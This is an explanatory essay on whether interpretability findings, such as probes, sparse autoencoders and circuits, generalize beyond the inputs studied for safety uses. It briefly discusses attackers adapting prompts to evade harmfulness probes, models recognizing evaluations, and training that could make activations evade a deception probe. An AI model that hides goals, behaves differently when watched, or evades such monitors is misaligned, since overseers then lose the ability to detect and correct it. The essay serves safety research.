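# Which safety uses of interpretability need findings that hold beyond the inputs studied

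## What interpretability studies and on which inputs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inside of a neural network to explain what the network does. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, defines it broadly as any work that aims to explain or analyze an AI model, whether by studying the model's representations, explaining one behavior or uncovering a mechanism. Researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A finding is a claim about the network's internals, such as that a certain direction in the activations represents refusal or that a certain component responds to bugs in code. Researchers arrive at a finding by running the model on a particular set of inputs. People who work on AI safety often want to apply the finding to inputs that nobody has run, and how far they can do so depends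 on the finding and its intended use.

### From text to activations to output

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it to them. One part of a layer, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another part, the MLP, works on each token separately and consists of many small units called neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text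 and repeats the process.

At each layer, a model turns a text of *n* tokens into *n* vectors. Each vector is a list of unlabeled numbers, usually thousands long.

### What the main techniques yield

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off the activations. Researchers collect texts that someone has labeled harmful or harmless, run the model on them, record the activations at one layer and fit the classifier to the labels. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this for requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The plainest design they tested, the linear probe, gives each text the score

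score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where x₁ to xₙ are the activation vectors at the *n* tokens and w is a vector of weights that training sets. The system adds a constant, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and raises a flag if it exceeds a chosen threshold. Probes are cheap because the model computes the activations anyway. The best ones in this work performed about as well as a second language model that read every request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

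A probe can only answer a question that somebody thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few components from a very large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·W₁ + f₂(x)·W₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each W is a direction called a feature, and each f(x) is the feature's strength on this input, which is either zero or positive. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so most strengths end up at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The researchers labeled features by looking at the texts that activated them most, and found one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstruction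 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Such a label is a guess about what the feature does in the model, and researchers test it by intervening. One such intervention is steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector in the activations to change the model's behavior. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

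Ablation goes the other way and disables a component to see what depends on it. Something close to it appears in the same work. A feature for errors in code was active on a short Python program with a misspelled variable name, and the model correctly predicted an error message. With the feature forced strongly negative, the model predicted the number that the program would have printed without the mistake. (Strict ablation would only have set the feature to zero.)

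Circuits are sets of components that together compute something, and finding one means working out which components feed into which. Templeton and colleagues found part of one, a feature that is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function that does. When the model had to work out the result of such code, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer. When the researchers switched it on for a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. A full description of the circuit would also include the earlier components that compute the feature and the later ones that use it.

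The newest of these techniques translates activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, and the NLA's text named "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model had written it. The texts can be wrong, and some contain details that were not in the input.

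### The inputs behind a finding

Each of these techniques starts from a choice of inputs, which is easy to forget once a feature has a name. Shone and Dunlap point out that probes, SAEs and steering vectors all need either labeled examples or a trained dictionary of features. Their alternative uses the model's neurons directly, without training, but they still choose neurons partly by the passages that make them fire. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on a text-only dataset that included none of the chat-formatted dialogue in which people use the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes another SAE trained on a single public collection of chatbot conversations. Work on circuits tends to be narrower still. Orgad and colleagues observe that many circuit studies look at the prediction of a single next token, and that the insights may not carry over to the long stretches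 of text that models generate in real use.

The studied distribution of a finding is the range of inputs on which researchers made and tested the finding. An input is out of distribution if it differs systematically from those inputs. A harmful request that comes from the same source as a probe's training examples, but isn't one of them, is new without being out of distribution. If the probe scores well on a thousand such requests, that is evidence only about requests from that source.

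The code-error feature shows how a finding can fail beyond the inputs studied. Templeton and colleagues first saw it fire on a misspelled variable in Python, which fitted "typos", "typos in Python" and "errors in code" equally well. The feature also fired on misspelled variables in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It did fire on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. They then described the feature as responding to a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not every kind. Each test widened the range of inputs studied and ruled out a description that had fitted the earlier ones. Had they stopped after the first program, they could have labelled the feature a "typo detector" without knowing that it doesn't fire on misspelled English.

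*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post, makes the same point about the field in general. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents support claims by the company Goodfire that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. On this view, a theory is useful when it predicts what happens in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests trying several kinds of text, including gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

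### A probe on unfamiliar documents

Suppose a company trains a linear probe to detect harmful requests, using short English prompts. The probe works well on new short English prompts. The company then uses it in a service where people upload long documents in many languages.

A linear probe that averages over tokens can fail on long inputs because the harmful part is diluted. A harmful passage of 20 tokens makes up 40% of a 50-token prompt but only 0.1% of a 20,000-token document. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones, either by missing harmful passages or by raising false alarms. A design that learns how much weight to give each token raised too many false alarms on long texts. Training on long documents could help, but it raised the cost of training more than tenfold. They got better results from a design that uses the highest-scoring tokens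 instead of an average. Even so, broad generalization also required more varied training data, and attackers who adapted their prompts to the probe still succeeded about as often as before.

A probe trained in one language may also work less well in others. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) fits a harmfulness probe to English activations only, then scores it on other languages. When the test includes "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the probe separates harmful from harmless less well in languages with less text available for training. The decline doesn't show up when the harmless prompts are obviously innocent, so a company that tested its probe in Swahili with only such prompts might miss it.

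A probe's threshold may also be wrong for new inputs, even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, because all its scores may shift up or down. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

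Findings can still hold beyond the inputs studied. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes for detecting conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes were trained only on synthetic data, and they generalized robustly to varied real conversations. The company in the example could also have findings that generalize, but its results on short English prompts would look equally good if they didn't.

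The model can change as well as the inputs, because developers keep training their models after researchers have studied them. A tool built on the old version may not work on the new one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear how well activation-to-text tools generalize beyond the setting they were trained for. They found, though, that a natural language autoencoder mostly kept working after light retraining of its model.

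### Why safety work raises the question

Developers test a model in situations they can think of and build, then release it into others. Ordinary tests also look only at what the model writes, and a model can behave well in a test for reasons that will not apply after release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a more recent concern at Anthropic that as models grow more capable, more of their reasoning takes place internally and never appears in their output, so methods that rely on reading the output may catch less.

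Studying a model's internals seems to offer a way around both problems. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that appears safe in training will be safe in deployment. For this, they write, "we need to know that our analysis will hold off-distribution". They think this is especially true for anyone who wants to use interpretability in an affirmative safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe.

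"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives two reasons for optimism that SAE features generalize beyond their training data. Its SAEs were trained only on text, yet many features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded correctly to images. Features also often responded to both abstract discussion of a concept and concrete examples of it. For instance, the feature for security vulnerabilities was active on prose about vulnerabilities and on code that contained them. If that pattern is general, an SAE whose training text includes discussion of deception might detect actual deception.

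Both observations are encouraging, but neither fully meets the condition. The images were new to the SAE but not to Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts images as input. The result suggests that the SAE had found directions the model uses for both text and pictures, but it leaves open what happens on inputs that are also unfamiliar to the model. The hope about deception requires that a feature fire reliably whenever its concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues report that they had trouble measuring this. They could measure the converse well, that the concept is present when the feature fires strongly. They also believed that they had found only a small part of the model's features. They call the observations "very preliminary" and warn readers not to infer too much from them. They also note that a feature for lying may show only that a model represents the concept of lying, not that it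 lies.

How far a finding must hold beyond the inputs studied depends on its use. Safety teams use, or hope to use, findings about a model's internals in six ways. After a model does something harmful, investigators want to explain what caused the behavior on that occasion. When a model refuses a request, developers want to know what inside it produced the refusal and whether a user could get around it. Before a release, auditors search a model for goals that it acquired in training and that its answers do not reveal. During deployment, monitors read the model's activations as it runs and flag misuse or misbehavior. Developers planning further training want to predict its effects on the model, including unintended ones. Some researchers want to prove that a model will stay within stated bounds on every input of a given kind.

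## How general a finding has to be, and what decides it

Whether a finding is general enough for a use depends on the distribution of inputs it was studied on (S) and the inputs somebody wants to use it on (T). Studying the same part of a model on a different S can lead to a different finding.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT, an early language model, and read the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. These were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron fired most strongly for sentences beginning with a date, and in novels for characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the neurons they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections.

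S can also be smaller than the dataset it comes from. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the illusion partly to looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. The top ten sentences out of 164,246 don't show what the neuron does on an ordinary Quora question, so "song meanings" might be a poor description even for Quora questions.

### Four degrees of generality

The table defines four kinds of claim, with a supposed refusal direction r as the example. "Error" is the share of inputs on which the claim is wrong.

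| Claim | What T contains | What it asserts about T | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-case | One run, which investigators examine directly | A statement about that run and no other | On this prompt, removing r would have turned the refusal into an answer |
| Distribution-bound | New inputs from the same source as S | Average error is at most e | Removing r turns 95% of refusals into answers on prompts like those tested |
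| Transfer | Inputs, or a model, that differ from those studied by a stated change | Average error after that change is at most e′ | Removing r still does so when the prompts are in Swahili |
| Worst-case | Any inputs from a domain D, including ones that somebody picked to cause a failure | No error on any of them | On every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, the model refuses if r is above a set level |

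A worst-case claim about D covers any transfer that stays within D. A distribution-bound claim does not imply single-case claims in the same way. If removing r works on 95% of prompts, the prompt an investigator cares about may still be among the other 5%.

Claims about a single case are narrow, but they can be hard to establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the causal evidence they need, using refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that supports only the claim that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers have shown an effect under the conditions they tested, which may not extend to new jailbreaks. The most demanding claim is about what change inside the model would have made it refuse a particular prompt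 that got past its training. Even when researchers can establish this, the finding applies only to that one run.

Papers often blur these differences. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One recurring pattern was to state a result from a single distribution as if it held generally.

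Worst-case claims can also allow a small, bounded error. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose describing a network by a reduced set of features and proving that everything left out can change a chosen behavior by no more than a stated amount. They think a probabilistic bound is achievable and would like a strict one. In their view, current tools can't guarantee anything about what they miss.

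### The finding, the tool and the conclusion

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, and investigators apply a natural language autoencoder to its activations. The text it produces suggests that the model took the files for test data. This finding concerns one run, but the tool may not have been trained on activations from a transcript like this one, so trusting the text requires assuming that the tool still works on such transcripts. If the developer then concludes that the model will delete files whenever it takes them for test data, the conclusion covers many runs nobody has examined.

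So a use may need a tool that generalizes even when it doesn't need a general finding. Monitoring with a probe often works this way. Each flag is about one conversation, but a flag is worth acting on only if the probe works on conversations of that kind.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it as an open question whether methods work on other architectures, and as a separate one whether conclusions hold across model families. Most of the research is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so it is hard to tell which observations are specific to transformers.

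A conclusion can also hold more widely than the finding behind it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured how much each attention head, one of the separate units that make up a layer's attention, attends to the immediately preceding token. It covered four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. Heads that did this strongly tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. Their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing. A claim about position, such as "the third head in layer 4 attends to the previous token", is therefore a poor candidate for transfer to another model, even though the broader claim that models like these develop such a head early in training held across all four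 sizes.

Trott lists five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another: its function, its position, when it develops, how it interacts with other components, and its geometry in the weights. Anyone who claims that a finding transfers between models should say which of these they mean. A company that wants to reuse an ablation on its next model needs to know the mechanism's position or have a way to find it again, but it needs neither if it only wants to know whether the next model will have the mechanism.

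### Four questions about a use

How general a finding has to be depends partly on whether the use needs an existence claim or an absence claim. An auditor can show that a model has a hidden goal with one convincing instance, however odd the prompt that exposed it, but showing that it has none means ruling out every prompt and every part of the model where one might appear. If a thousand inputs drawn at random from S reveal nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the problem occurs on less than about 0.3% of such inputs. That is a distribution-bound claim, which is weaker than the absence claim the auditor wanted. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly say a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

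How general a finding has to be depends on whether somebody can check the tool's output by other means. If a tool suggests a motive for a model's action, researchers can look for its source in the training data, or edit the transcript and rerun the model to see whether the action changes. The tool then only has to produce leads that are right often enough to be worth following, and a failure outside S may waste no more than an afternoon. But such checks only catch wrong leads. They don't reveal problems the tool missed, so they can't support an absence claim.

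A finding does not need to be as general if the team can retrain the tool as inputs drift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to express a negative sentiment and becomes slang for something positive, and describes retraining or fine-tuning on new data as one response. Retraining a probe on recent examples brings into S some inputs that used to lie outside it, and the probe then needs to hold up only until the next round. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes robustness in large general-purpose models as closer to monitoring a changing system than to certifying a fixed classifier. However, retraining needs labels and comes after the first failures, so it helps little when a developer must decide once whether to release a model, or when the first failure would be catastrophic.

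Attackers and training can both push T away from S. Attackers search for inputs on which a monitor fails, as those who adapted their prompts to Google's probes did. If developers reward a model for not triggering a deception probe, the model may become less deceptive, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer detects deception. Attacks and this second effect of training both fill T with inputs on which the tool fails, so a low average error on S is a poor guide to the error on T. Ordinary drift is milder because it doesn't select for inputs that cause failure.

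A single-case finding may be enough to show that a model has some property, if somebody can check the claim and nobody is manipulating the inputs. Claiming that a model lacks a property requires a worst-case finding when nobody can check the claim and the model is under pressure to hide the property. For most other uses, how general the finding has to be depends on how far T can move before the team notices, and how much harm occurs in the meantime.

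### How much error the unfamiliar inputs can add

Suppose that a share q of the inputs in use comes from outside S, and that the rest resemble S. Let e be the error inside S and u the error outside it. Then

total error = (1 − q)·e + q·u

The team has measured e but not u. In the worst case the finding is wrong on every unfamiliar input, so u is 1 and

total error ≤ (1 − q)·e + q

With e = 1% and q = 5%, the total can reach 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%, almost six times the error the team measured.

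More testing inside S gives a more precise estimate of e and may help the team reduce it. But e appears only in the first term. At e = 0.1%, the limit would still be 5.095%, and at e = 0 it would be 5%. Halving q instead would lower the limit to 3.475%. The team could do that by adding some of the unfamiliar inputs to S or by not using the tool on them.

This limit is pessimistic because findings often hold to some extent outside S. If u were 10%, the total would be only 1.45%, but the team needs evidence about inputs outside S to claim the lower figure.

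Machine-learning theory has a more informative bound for classifiers, so it applies most directly to probes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents results of this kind, which in outline take the form

error on T ≤ error on S + divergence between S and T + λ

The divergence measures how different the two sets of inputs look, and unlabeled samples from T are enough to estimate it. λ is the combined error, on S and T, of the best single classifier for both. Estimating λ usually takes some labeled examples from T. λ can be large even when the inputs look the same, for instance because a word has changed its meaning. When λ is large, no classifier does well on both S and T, and no amount of training on S alone will produce a good one for T.

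### Three hard cases

*A rare input can belong to S.* Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 from a source contains a particular kind of coded request. Such a prompt is in distribution, because anyone who kept sampling from the source would eventually draw one. But a test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including one. If the finding fails on all such prompts, they add just 0.001 percentage points to the average error, so a distribution-bound claim can still be true. If those prompts matter, the team has to collect them deliberately and test on them separately, or establish a worst-case claim.

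Translating a harmful request from English into Swahili keeps its meaning but systematically changes its tokens, so the translated request is out of distribution for a finding made on English prompts. Saying that the finding also holds in Swahili is a transfer claim, and it has to be tested.

Much smaller changes than translation can matter to a model. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put single-character typos into 5% of the words in exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. These figures measure the models' answers, not their internals, but they show that two inputs having the same meaning to a person is a weak reason to assume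 that a model will process them in the same way.

Suppose a model behaves well in a developer's test but badly on what looks like the same task after release. An unchanged model does the same computation on the same input, apart from randomness in how it picks tokens. So if the test caused the difference in behavior, something in the input must differ, such as an implausible company name or an empty inbox. The real task is then out of distribution for findings from the test, even though the developer may not know what the difference is. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is therefore a problem of transferring findings from inputs that look like tests to inputs that don't.

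This case also shows why S should cover more than the user's question. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the format, scoring rule and judge as part of a benchmark's distribution, and people's goals and the way they interact with the model as part of the deployment distribution. A question asked on its own and the same question asked in the middle of a long task where the model has access to email may belong to different distributions.

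### Does "distribution" mean anything for models trained on the internet?

A critic can object that these definitions depend on knowing which inputs are new to a model, which nobody can fully determine. Modern language models have trained on much of the public internet, and *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the size of the training data makes it difficult to say what a model has not seen. Suresh and colleagues agree that true out-of-distribution datasets are hard to define for such models. For their cleanest experiment, they trained a small model from scratch on simple stories with no typos, so they could be confident typos were new to it.

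The objection is a serious one for claims about what is new to the model. S, however, is the set of inputs on which researchers studied a finding, and they can describe it even if they know nothing about the model's training data. A probe's S might be 10,000 English prompts of under 100 tokens. Swahili prompts are outside it whether or not the model has read a great deal of Swahili. (If it has, the probe is more likely to transfer, but that is a separate matter.)

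People can also specify how general a finding has to be for a particular use without a general theory of what counts as a distribution. They only need to name the shift across which the finding must hold, such as "from short prompts to documents of 20,000 tokens" or "from this model to the same model after another month of training". They can collect examples of both shifts and test the finding on them.

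That reply is less convincing for shifts that nobody has thought to name. A monitor will encounter some of these, and an absence claim has to hold under all of them. Measuring how unusual an input is might help. Suresh and colleagues found that nearly 30% more SAE features became active in their small model when every word contained a typo. Their score for unusual inputs combines how badly the SAE reconstructs the activations with how strongly features fire that were rarely active in the SAE's training data. Successful jailbreaks also registered as out of distribution. A team could use such a score to decide when to distrust its tools, without needing a list of the model's training data. But the score depends on the SAE's training data, and a high score doesn't establish that any particular finding has failed.

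### Earlier ways of sorting interpretability work

Several schemes sort interpretability research by its purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six orientations by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. One, the pragmatic orientation, works on tasks that stand in for safety problems, while another, the ambitious orientation, aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms. A project's orientation does not determine how general its findings must be. A pragmatic team building a monitor against attackers may need a more general finding than an ambitious team mapping a circuit out of curiosity. The paper lists the question of when safety requires mechanistic understanding among the field's open problems.

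Orgad and colleagues rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well the evidence supports taking it. Under their checklist, results should generalize across variations in the setting and across random seeds. This is a sensible default but the wrong test for some uses. An explanation of one incident can be valuable even if the same thing never happens again. A defense against attackers can pass every variation its designers tried and still fail.

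Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a good stand-in task, which pragmatic researchers might consider enough, is informative only if the stand-in picks out something in the model that also matters beyond that task. The stand-in task supplies S and the real safety problem supplies T, so a pragmatic result depends on a transfer claim even when nobody states one.

Alignment researchers have also ranked tools by strength. The weakest in one ranking are partial tools, which help people understand a chosen piece of a model. Comprehensive tools can settle whether a property exists anywhere in the model. Even stronger tools keep working after developers have trained the model on the tools' output, or when the model tries to evade them. These last requirements correspond to whether anything pushes T away from S.

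Some of these researchers call comprehensive tools "worst-case", which is easy to confuse with worst-case claims about inputs. A tool could examine every neuron in a model, but only on Quora questions. A worst-case claim about inputs could cover every possible input to a single neuron and leave the rest of the model unexplained. The claim that no part of a model will pursue a hidden goal on any input has to cover both the whole model and every possible input.

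## Evidence on whether model internals predict behavior on unseen inputs

Researchers can directly test whether a finding transfers to new inputs by studying a model on one set, using its internals to predict what it will do on a different set, and then running it to check. Most interpretability work instead tests a finding by intervening on the model, for instance by ablating a component, often on the same kind of input that produced the finding.

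In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether model internals predict behavior on unseen inputs, using 270 small Transformers. They chose a task with two possible rules that gave the same answer on every training example, so a model's performance on such examples could not show which rule it had learned.

### Counting and nesting parentheses

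Each model reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to come after an opening one that it can close. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are

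counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

Every training string passed both rules or failed both. For example, `(())` passes both, and `()))` fails both because it has one opening and three closing parentheses. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings that pass the counting rule and fail the nesting rule, such as `))((()`:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
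|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) |
| o(j) − c(j) | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing parentheses, so the counting rule gives "true". The nesting rule gives "false" because the string starts with a closing parenthesis.

The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training data and weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. All of them scored at least 99% on new strings of the familiar kind, but their results on the test strings varied widely. 66 models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Only three rejected them all, so most "nesting" models follow the nesting rule only approximately.

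### Predicting the rule from attention

The models give their answer at a marker that ends the string. Li and colleagues looked at which symbols each attention head attends to from that marker. They call a symbol a violation if o(j) is less than c(j) at its position, which is true of the first three symbols in the table. Some heads attended more to every violation than to any other symbol, and some did the reverse. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did either on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of symbol. Strings like `()))` contain both, so the researchers could find these heads without running any test strings.

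The prediction was that models with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the two- and three-layer models that rejected more than half, 68% had a hierarchical head. The other 32% must check nesting by some other means, which is possible because attention spread evenly over the string is enough to do so. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

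Li and colleagues also compared the heads with a much simpler predictor, the settings used to train each model. They scored both by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen non-nesting one (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
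| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings were available for comparison, knowing how a model was trained was more useful for predicting its behavior on unseen inputs than examining its internals. The internals helped when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, but the head rule still misordered about a quarter of the pairs.

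### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

The hierarchical heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads, which were far more common, do so only if the string ends on a violation, meaning it has more closing than opening parentheses overall, and otherwise attend to the other symbols.

Li and colleagues tested whether these patterns cause nesting by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. A model that relied on the patterns to nest should then accept more of the test strings. Models with violation-detecting heads did accept more, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. The attention in the sign-matching models had therefore been suppressing nesting, even though it predicted nesting. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

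This reversal depends on classifying the heads by what they do on the test strings. When the researchers classified them by what they do on familiar strings, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. One reason for the difference is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favored violations on the test strings. Even descriptions of what a head attends to did not always hold on the test strings.

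The same ablation hardly mattered on familiar strings, where it lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across models, its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at just 0.24. A researcher who had ablated attention only on familiar strings could reasonably have concluded that these patterns were unimportant. Li and colleagues suspect that backup components compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable elsewhere. Whatever the reason, "ablating this component changes nothing" is a distribution-bound claim. (Steering has a similar problem, since a feature that controls behavior on one dataset may not do so on another.)

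### A leftover heuristic

Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay followed neither the nesting rule nor the counting rule on the test strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. This rule rejects `))((()`, as nesting does, but accepts `())(`, as counting does.

These models can't have been using the shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets every true string right but only half of the false ones, which would have given them an accuracy of about 75% instead of 99%. Li and colleagues think the models picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it on familiar strings without losing it. Other one-layer models seemed to pass through a phase of using the shortcut during training, and no model trained with weight decay ended up with it. Both observations support this explanation, but the researchers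 did not isolate the components responsible.

An auditor who tested one of these models only on familiar strings would have missed the shortcut. The overall score on the test strings was also misleading. It was about 55% because about 55% of those strings begin with a closing parenthesis, but a model that had partly learned the nesting rule could score the same. The researchers could see the shortcut only by checking which strings each model accepted.

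### Forming questions

The researchers repeated the study with 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, trained to turn English statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

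Some models had a head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly applied the main-clause rule to unfamiliar sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did. Since about two-thirds of all the models followed this rule, guessing it for every model would have been right almost as often as predicting from the head. The heads did help predict behavior, but less than in the parenthesis models. Ablating them barely changed behavior on familiar or unfamiliar sentences, so the attention pattern predicted behavior without supporting or suppressing it.

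### Causal features as predictors of errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, give more support to causal analysis. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict whether its answers were right. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds.

Their most successful method starts by finding the part of the activations that carries the key intermediate result. The researchers swap that part between familiar prompts and check that the answer changes as it should. To judge an answer to a new prompt, they copy the same part from the new prompt into runs on *k* familiar prompts and compute

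score = (runs that give the same answer as the new prompt) / k

A high score suggests that the model reached its answer in the usual way, so the method predicts that the answer is right.

When the prompts used a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, the model's accuracy on the price task fell from 96% to 91%. The AUROC of a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the last token of the prompt fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while the causal method's fell from 0.907 to 0.856. The probe was slightly better on familiar prompts, so a comparison on those alone would have favored it, but the causal method was the best method on eight of ten shifts, which included typos, translated prompts and distracting text.

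The method requires some knowledge of how the model does the task. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where the researchers knew little about the mechanism beyond the shared format, the method did no better on familiar questions than the model's own confidence. Some representations in early layers also had a large causal effect on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

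These results are compatible with those on parentheses because the two studies made different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow before giving it any test strings. Huang and colleagues have to run the model on each new prompt and read its activations. Their method could flag a doubtful answer as the model produces it, but developers can't use it before release to predict which prompts will cause trouble.

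### Whether a known circuit survives a changed prompt

Researchers have also tested whether circuits found on one type of prompt work on others. A popular test case is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work found a circuit for this in GPT-2 small and described it as a short procedure that finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains.

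Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt. Both names then appeared twice, so the procedure should have failed, but GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. The isolated circuit preferred the right name 1.285 times as strongly as the full model did, and 2.586 times as strongly when the prompt mentioned Mary a third time.

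The circuit succeeded because of how it was tested. Researchers isolate a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. Here, that cut the connections through which the second "Mary" would have competed with the second "John", which pushed the circuit toward the right answer. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found all 26 of the original components, with 10 or 20 extra connections. Although the list of components transferred almost perfectly, the description of what they do led to a wrong prediction.

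The problem can arise without a change of prompt. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits from an image classifier reached an accuracy of 0.95 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, while the full network reached only 0.78. Anyone who used such a circuit to predict the network's mistakes would miss many of them.

Even a component that reappears across prompts may work differently from one to the next. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the same task. One important attention head in GPT-2 received different signals depending on which name came first. If the correct name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and if it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

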